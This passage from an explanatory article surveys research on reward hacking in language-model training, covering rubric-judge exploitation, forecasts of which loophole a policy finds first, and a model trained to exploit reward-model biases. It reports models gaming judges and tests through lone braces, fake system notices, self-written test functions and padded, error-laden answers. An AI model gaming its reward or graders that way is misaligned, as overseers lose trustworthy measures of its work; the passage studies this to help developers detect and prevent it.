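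That exception disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.9. If it then starts cleaning the attic every day and stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. A very small gain in proxy reward can come with a large loss in anything the proxy leaves out.

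Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A judge meets this condition if it scores everything three points too high, but not if it slightly overrates headings.

Language models choose words at random, so the result is hard to avoid by restricting the policy. It still applies to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog post that summarises the paper, it also covers policies close to a given starting policy, so keeping the policy near its starting point doesn't make a flawed judge unhackable. Interesting unhackable proxies exist if the policy must come from a finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects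 the theorem about these proxies by adding a condition that excludes a degenerate case. According to the blog post, these proxies will probably be of little practical use because they come from changing the true reward very slightly.

The definition is very strict, though. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, even if the difference is tiny and training would never lead from one to the other. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because it gives nothing for solving climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes would never learn to do that. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the condition as clearly too restrictive to define a reasonable proxy.

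The theorem is best taken to mean that improving a judge can't guarantee it will be unhackable unless it becomes perfect. A better judge can still reduce how much quality is lost and delay the loss, as larger reward models did in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

### Runs in which quality never rises

True quality does not rise and then fall in every failed run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four paths it can take under an imperfect proxy: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve. The list draws on the analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

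Quality can also level off while the proxy keeps rising. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models from three families and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward came without any gain in quality, while the gold reward plateaued. Their two proxy reward models were equally accurate before training but led to different habits. In at least 97% of test questions, policies trained with one invented details about things that don't exist, while policies trained with the other dodged 67% to 98% of factual questions.

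*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model, trained with GRPO, whose accuracy declined from the first checkpoints. The proxy reward climbed while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The finished model's answers were also longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

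As shown earlier, quality rises at first if its covariance with the score is positive and falls if it is negative. In the trick example, the covariance starts at about +0.8 because the trick is rare and the judge is right about everything else, so quality rises until the trick becomes common among the selected answers. With the plain and confident styles, the covariance was negative and quality fell immediately. Quality also falls immediately in the square room if overstating certainty lowers it more than checking facts raises it, since the arrows are then more than 90 degrees apart.

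This suggests a test that needs no training. A developer can sample several responses to each prompt from the starting policy, score them with both the training judge and a stricter one, and check whether the two scores rise together. The comparison must be among responses to the same prompt, because a judge that only separates easy questions from hard ones can agree with the stricter judge overall but provides no training signal under GRPO. A positive result predicts only the early part of the run, and only roughly, because an update for one prompt also changes the responses to others. The test cannot reveal a rare trick like the one in the table.

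Quality can also seem to fall from the start of a run because the first measurement came too late. If accuracy peaks at step 10 and the first checkpoint is at step 15, only the decline is visible. This affects which model a developer should keep. If quality rose before it fell, a checkpoint from partway through the run is worth keeping, though the proxy reward doesn't show which one. If quality fell from the first step, the best model is the one from before training, and stopping earlier only limits the damage.

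## When a model's rubric score rises, how much of the gain is real?

A rubric divides one judgement into many small ones, so when a policy's rubric score rises, experimenters can check each criterion to see which of the new points the policy earned. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) did this and found two sources of false gains. Sometimes the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. At other times the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the responses get worse in an important respect that the rubric leaves out.

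### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Each criterion j has a weight w_j. The judge's verdict s_j is 1 if it thinks the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the available points that the response collects:

reward = Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presented rubric scores as a middle ground between rewards that a program can check and reward models trained on preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues took their prompts and rubrics from *RubricHub* (2026), a large dataset in which language models wrote the criteria.

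Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the policy answers: "Pinch the soft part of your nose for a few minutes. If the bleeding doesn't stop, see a doctor, and tell them which medicines you take." A careful judge and a lenient one might mark it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose | 5 | No | Yes |
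| Says to keep pinching for 10 to 15 minutes | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says to get medical help if the bleeding doesn't stop | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that blood-thinning medicines can prolong a nosebleed | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions dry air as a common cause | 2 | No | No |
| Does not recommend tilting the head back | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The careful judge gives the answer a reward of 6/20, or 0.30, and the lenient judge gives it 18/20, or 0.90. A much better answer that met every criterion except the one about dry air would also get 0.90 from the lenient judge, so training against that judge would not favor the better answer.

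### One judge for training, three for measurement

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four main runs, using a weak and then a strong training judge in each of two domains, medicine and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A panel of three more capable models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses with the same grading prompt. The panel's verdicts were not used in the reward.

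Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In most of its mistakes, it gave credit that the majority refused, which happened on 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues found smaller differences between the judges when they compared each one with about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge scored 80 in both, about the same as each panel member. The panel is therefore useful mainly because its members come from different developers and must all agree, and less because each member marks better than the strong training judge.

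### How much of the new credit is undeserved

Mahmoud and colleagues measure exploitation among the criteria that the training judge newly credits during a stretch of training. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 200 criteria and the whole panel rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%. A criterion that two members reject and one accepts doesn't count as exploitation, which makes the measure conservative.

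Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate, or the share of new credit that the panel unanimously rejected, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The strong judge substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

The rate starts well above zero because the weak judge gave undeserved credit even before training. The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the available points in medicine. At that level, the weak judge would have credited roughly 18 of every 100 criteria correctly and 10 wrongly, so more than a third of its credit was wrong. The rate's rise of about 25 points is a better measure of what training added than the rate itself.

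Some of the improvement was real even under the weak judge. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores in medicine, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much as the smaller model's. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that using a larger policy did not change the gap between proxy and gold reward.

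Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which come with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the marking. The scores are percentages:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the other policy kept nearly all of its own. The weak judge's scores didn't show the peak, but a signal the researchers calculated from the policy's probabilities did.

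Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same thing when they trained a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a hard subset of HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy climbed to 72%, but the score from a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%. In science, the stricter judge's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

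### Three kinds of judging error

To identify the weak judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues collected criteria that it had credited and the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into types. Three kinds of error recurred, and the lenient judge in the nosebleed example makes all of them.

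The weak judge gave full credit for part of a compound criterion. The first criterion requires leaning forward *and* pinching, but the answer mentions only pinching. The judge made this mistake even though the experiment's grading prompt included an explicit instruction to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it.

It also treats implied content as stated. The answer tells the user to inform the doctor about their medicines, but the criterion also requires it to explain that some medicines thin the blood. A knowledgeable reader can guess that reason, but the user may not.

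The third error is loose matching, in which the judge accepts a statement on the right topic in place of the specific claim the rubric requires. For example, it may accept "pinch your nose for a few minutes" when the rubric requires "10 to 15 minutes", but a user who follows the vaguer instruction may let go too early.

In all three errors, the judge gives credit to a response that mentions a subject but doesn't deal with it properly. A policy can then raise its score by mentioning more subjects, which is usually easier than getting each one right. The classification assumes that the panel was right, since GPT-5.4 was explaining disagreements in which it had already taken a side.

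### When the rubric score is right and the answer is worse

A judge that made none of these errors could still reward a bad answer. For example, a response could meet all six nosebleed criteria and then add, "If your nose is sore, take an aspirin." Aspirin makes bleeding harder to stop, but no criterion mentions it, so the response would still score 20 out of 20.

To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The panel judged each pair of answers both with the rubric and without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in ability between judges can't explain the reversal.

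In the rubric-free comparison, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. A stronger training judge reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Overall quality in medicine, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

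The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points and the rubric-free panel preferred the original in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. HealthBench *scores* can't reliably show this kind of loss because they also come from a rubric, which is why the strong judge's policy could look so good in the HealthBench table above.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Rubrics Fail* that medical rubrics have such gaps. They planted one clinically relevant error in an answer without consulting the rubric, left the rest unchanged, and then scored both versions. The scores were often identical, and in one example a hundredfold dosing error made no noticeable difference. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis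 or treatment. Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion specified the fact that was wrong. Farrow and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their experiment doesn't show how often training produces answers with errors that the rubric misses.

### How far to trust a rubric-free judge

Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to count false claims and to score a response that listed many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's short answers.

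The wording of the comparison prompt can change the result a great deal. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy model on the same rubric collection, but with a different judge and several versions of the reward. One of the resulting models beat the original on 20.7% of medical prompts when compared using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free prompt, and on 88.6% when compared using a prompt from an earlier paper on rubric training. The model trained on the ordinary rubric reward won on only 3.1% with the first prompt, and Ryu and colleagues left it out of the comparison with the second.

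Whether a gain looks real can also depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares models before and after rubric training in four fields, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna judging without a rubric. Both nearly always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing. In medicine, both preferred the original model, DeepSeek in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek preferring the original in 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%.

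Some evidence suggests that people judge complex work more accurately by comparing examples directly than by scoring each against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess AI-written legal documents at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they identified the intended order 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores gave the intended order only 54.2% of the time, where chance would be 50%, and scoring took more than twice as long. The study covers only 30 tasks, and the researchers created the quality levels by varying the prompt, so a rubric might be better at detecting other kinds of difference.

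### Does the balance of the rubric explain the loss?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics said too much about what to include and too little about what to avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the response to be free of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric author can list the five things a nosebleed answer should contain but not every false or irrelevant thing it might contain.

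The changes during training fit this explanation. In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of presence criteria the policy satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

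But these results are only correlational. Length, disclaimers, facts and mistakes all increased during the same run, so we can't tell which change caused which. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared different checkpoints' answers to the same prompt, answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). The extra mistakes therefore seem to have come with the extra claims, but a judge that favored long answers could have produced the same pattern. Testing the cause requires another run in which only the rubric changes, and the researchers propose reweighting the criteria, adding negative ones or updating the rubric during training. They also ran each setting with only one random seed, so their error bars show how much the results vary between test prompts, not between training runs.

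Ryu and colleagues later changed the reward directly. Increasing the weight of the absence criteria raised the trained model's win rate over the original only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding a term that checked whether each sentence was both necessary and correct raised it to 68.0% instead. This suggests that the weights matter less than what the criteria cover. For example, making "does not recommend tilting the head back" worth ten points would not penalize the advice about aspirin.

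*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the points. Its experiments used three seeds per setting and measured appropriateness with physicians' criteria that played no part in training. Ordinary rubric training reduced the medical score from 54.1 to 26.0. These are the scores after training with one thing changed:

| Change to the training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
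| None | 26.0 |
| Triple the weight of critical criteria and drop formatting and duplicate ones | 25.3 |
| Halve the maximum response length | 27.1 |
| Group the criteria, and give credit only if a whole group is met | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss without any change to the criteria's wording. When points are simply added, a response can miss the most important criterion and make up points on the others. An answer that never explains how to pinch the nose could still earn 11 of the 20 points in the nosebleed rubric by meeting the other four criteria. But about two-thirds of the loss remained, and grouping helped much less in science, so adding points can't be the whole explanation either.

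Rubric training can also produce improvements that people recognise. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, which the researchers attribute to longer plans having more chances to meet a criterion and to AI judges tending to favour length. They then strictly limited the length of the final plan. They also gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the study, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. A length limit alone barely helped in medicine, so the guidelines may have mattered more than the limit here, but the two tasks are too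 different to be sure.

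## Can one predict which loophole a policy will find, and how soon?

A judge usually has several flaws, but a policy in training tends to exploit only one or two, and a developer can't predict which ones from a list of the flaws alone. A forecast also has to account for the policy's ability, because the policy may be too weak to find some of the flaws, as Huang and colleagues suspected of theirs.

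Lyu and colleagues propose a simple way to do this. Training can reinforce a pattern, such as a lone brace, only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates and call the result the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

The propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and N is the number of responses per training step, which was 256 in the experiments. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind in the first step. A developer can measure both rates before training by sampling the policy and showing the judge the pattern on a set of problems.

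Suppose the measurements come out like this:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is correct." | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| "{" | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.4% | 90% | 0.9 |

The brace would collect the most rewards, but someone who tested only the judge would worry most about "Thought process:", and someone who sampled only the policy would worry most about the bare claim of correctness.

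### Testing the forecast

Small policies hardly ever produce such patterns, which was the first obstacle. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct matched any of their fourteen patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded an average of fewer than 0.03 matching responses per training step.

So they made the patterns more common. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. They did this for three versions of the policy and rotated the doses, so each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. The seeding is artificial, but it lets the experiment test propensity as a cause, because the doses don't depend on what the judges accept.

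Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps, with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test responses that showed it, were wrong and got past the judge had risen by five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the one with the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The three runs without seeding showed no exploitation.

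The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so their results are less independent than they look. The patterns also replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect in practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore did ten more runs and recorded their predictions before training.

Six of these runs used only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

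| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 82 | step 60 |
| | Vague explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 62 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Vague explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 84 | step 60 |
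| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | | none |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Lyu and colleagues predicted the onset steps from a curve fitted to the main runs, which puts onset at roughly 280 divided by the exposure. All six onsets fell within the 90% range they had recorded, but that range is wide, from about half to nearly twice the predicted step. All six came earlier than predicted. The ranking of patterns therefore carried over to the new runs better than the timing did.

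The other four runs repeated earlier ones with a rule blocking one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of them, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two of the four, the rule blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, but another pattern replaced it after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure's one wrong prediction was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so the notice did little better than an ordinary attempt at the problem.

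### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

In some runs, Lyu and colleagues trained the policy on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. In others, they used easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. All 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems. In 12 pairs, the two runs differed only in the problems used. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems, and there was no pair in which it did so only in the run with easy problems.

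GRPO's advantage formula offers an explanation. If the judge rewards a share q of a group of eight responses, each rewarded response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

A lone brace that earns the only reward in its group has q = 1/8 and an advantage of 2.47. If five honest answers also earn a reward, q is 6/8 and the brace's advantage is 0.54. (The keyword example gave 2.65 for a single rewarded response because it used a slightly different standard deviation.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

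Rejections also affect whether an exploit spreads, because a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other responses in the group. Suppose the judge accepts a brace 60% of the time. On hard problems where the judge accepts 20% of responses, the brace's average advantage is about (0.6 − 0.2)/√(0.2 × 0.8), or +1.0. On easy problems where the judge accepts 65%, it is about −0.1, so training makes the brace slightly rarer. A version of the exposure score based on this difference separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones a little better than the original score did, but it also got the prediction about the system notice wrong.

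Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and the comparison also explains why that exploit doesn't always last. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, "{" took over first. Once most responses were braces, the average acceptance rate in a group approached the brace's own rate of 69%. "Thought process:" had a rate of 86%, which gave it an advantage over the typical response, and it had replaced the brace by the end of training.

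Hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. And easy tasks don't always protect a judge. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a Llama model with a billion parameters wrote short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas", with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The experimenters, at a company that builds tools for training models, changed how the visible part of the reward worked and counted the steps until half of the responses earned the bonus:

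| Visible reward | Steps |
|---|---|
| All checks must pass (almost never achieved) | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts (always achieved) | 47 |
| Any one check must pass (always achieved) | 51 |
| Average over all the checks | 58 |
| Average over seven of the checks | 77 |

The policy learned the trick sooner when the task was hopeless or already solved than when it could still improve gradually. A rule that forbade the letter "v", and therefore the word "silver", also made the policy learn the trick sooner, apparently because it made the visible task harder.

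The two experiments probably got different results on easy tasks because their rewards are structured differently. Prime Intellect's bonus is added to the task reward. When every response passes the visible checks, the bonus is the only remaining difference in reward between responses, and GRPO magnifies it. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a brace and a correct solution both earn a yes, so a brace earns no more than the correct answer the policy usually gives. Judges that give partial credit for style seem closer to Prime Intellect's setup.

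### Features that accompany good answers

In CHERRL, the policy exploited some of the planted bonuses hundreds of steps sooner than others. Wang and colleagues link this difference to how each rewarded feature was related to quality at the start of training. To measure that relationship, they took responses from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and counted a response as good if its clean score was above 0.5. They then divided the odds that a good response had the feature by the odds that any other response had it. If 20% of good responses and 10% of the others have a feature, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association.

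| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | "empower" | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | "feel free" | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |

Within each task, a higher ratio goes with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training for quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner. But the highest ratios are barely above 1, so the data mostly show that the policy was slow to find features that accompanied poor answers.

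Six runs is also a very small sample, and the pattern holds less well when the bonus changes. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5, "feel free" had a lower odds ratio than the rigid format but a much earlier onset. Those two features belong to different tasks, which may explain the reversal. The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature is at the start, and Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this matters a lot.

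Once the policy had found a feature, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how hard it was to produce. To measure difficulty, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for the words, the tone and the self-praise, but only 66% for the rigid format. In training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% of responses to 30%, while "feel free" rose from 20% to 60% in 18. The format took just as long to spread with a bonus of 1.0 as with 0.3. However, it was the only difficult feature, and it may have spread slowly for some other reason.

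### Learning about the judge from documents

Fine-tuning on examples of a trick can raise a policy's propensity to use it, and reading about a judge's weaknesses might too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such reading on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their paper, published by Anthropic, reproduces an earlier experiment in which the company deliberately built a model with a hidden objective.

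The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then sampled several responses to each prompt, counted how many biases each response catered to, and used DPO to favour the responses with the highest counts. They left five biases out of this stage, so the model's only training on those five came from the documents.

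The preference training increased exploitation of both the biases it covered and the five it didn't. In effect, the model had learned a general habit of exploiting the reward-model biases it had read about. This is a problem for forecasts that treat each bias separately, because rewarding the exploitation of one can make the policy more likely to exploit others that it rarely exploited at the start.

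The experiment made this outcome likely because, to get responses with high counts, the researchers told the model to maximise the reward model's score and wrote the start of its reasoning as a plan to exploit the biases. The effect also depended on the method. Supervised fine-tuning on the same high-scoring responses *reduced* exploitation of the five held-out biases, possibly because of a flaw in how the researchers filtered the data. When the model read about a new bias in a news article within the prompt, it exploited that bias only slightly more often than control biases, and the error bars largely overlapped.

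### Why the timing is harder to predict

Exposure compares patterns within one run, where they share the same learning rate and everything else. Predicting the step at which exploitation begins requires comparing different runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) did this with 325 runs in which small Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems. The loopholes were in the tests rather than in an AI judge. For example, one loophole let the model write its own test function and pass that.

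Policies that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset, the point where half of their responses exploited it. With the same starting policy, onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem. More responses per problem could make onset earlier, as one would expect, since a rare exploit then has more chances to appear and earn a reward. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit.

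Their solution is a simulator that keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities, then adjusts them using effects estimated from real runs. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset of exploitation for eight new training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. They also used the simulator to help pick problem orders, which delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

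The simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that already recognises the exploit. It can therefore predict when a known loophole will take over, but it can't find an unknown one.

A trick that is very rare before training can still become common. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps. But in another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus for the word "Tuesday", which appeared in only 0.16% of its stories before training. With 128 responses per step, its exposure was about 0.2. After 100 steps, the word appeared in 47.7% of stories. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, which probably explains much of the difference. A threshold measured in one set-up is therefore not a reliable safety limit for another.

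### Is it the judge's quality or its lead over the policy?

Developers can also choose a better judge. How fast and how far a policy exploits a judge might depend on the judge's own quality, or on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. If the gap matters, a judge that is safe for a weak policy could be unsafe for a strong one. Kenton and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse when the judge is weaker than the policy.

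In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared the two explanations using 12 combinations of policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved GSM8K problems, and the judges saw no answer key. Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang measured exploitation as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest possible rise, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as a half.

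To separate the explanations, Wang chose two comparisons in advance. The main one was this:

| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC before training | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Policy's accuracy before training | 33% | 61% |
| Capability gap (on a log-odds scale) | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Step at which exploitation reaches a half | 26 | 90 |
| Exploitation in steps 101–150 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

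Exploitation came 3.5 times sooner and went further with the 3B judge, even though that judge was further ahead of its policy. If the gap between judge and policy were decisive, exploitation should have come later. The second comparison pointed the same way.

Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC ended up less exploited (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap correlated more weakly with exploitation (−0.30), and the interval included zero. But Wang could not show that the two correlations differ, for either the speed or the extent of exploitation. The gap is calculated from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so with only two policies, the gap and the AUC mostly rise and fall together. The 12 combinations also share judges and policies, so they provide less information than 12 independent cases would.

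The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). That pairing showed no sign that the gap mattered, but the judge came from a different model family, and the larger judge used for comparison had already been exploited almost completely.

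No combination raised accuracy on new problems by more than four points. To check whether the judges were to blame, Wang rewarded correct answers instead, with the same settings. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so it had improved less under the judges than it could have. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance, so its flat accuracy under a judge isn't good evidence against the judge. The weakest judges did harm that policy, though. Its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with a one-billion-parameter judge.

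A judge's size is an unreliable guide to how easily it can be exploited. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but exploitation of judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Wang's result seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's ordinary accuracy was useless for predicting exploitation. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), yet on hard problems policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one. The findings probably differ because the policies found different kinds of exploits. Wang's policies learned to write fluent solutions with a missing step or an arithmetic slip. A test on ordinary wrong answers contains many of those errors, but few lone braces like the ones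 in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

### How far results from small models may carry

Every policy in these experiments had 4 billion parameters or fewer, except Anthropic's 70-billion-parameter model. GRPO calculates advantages the same way at any model size, so a reward that only one response in a group earns should have the same weight for a large model. There is also some direct evidence that results carry over between sizes. Deng and colleagues' simulator worked on a model several times larger than the one it had learned from, and Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to overoptimisation.

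The model family may matter more. In its progress report *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI says it was unexpectedly difficult to get Qwen 3 models to exploit programming tests through reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended this behavior to new problems much more readily. Most of the policies above are Qwen models, so other families might exploit a judge sooner.

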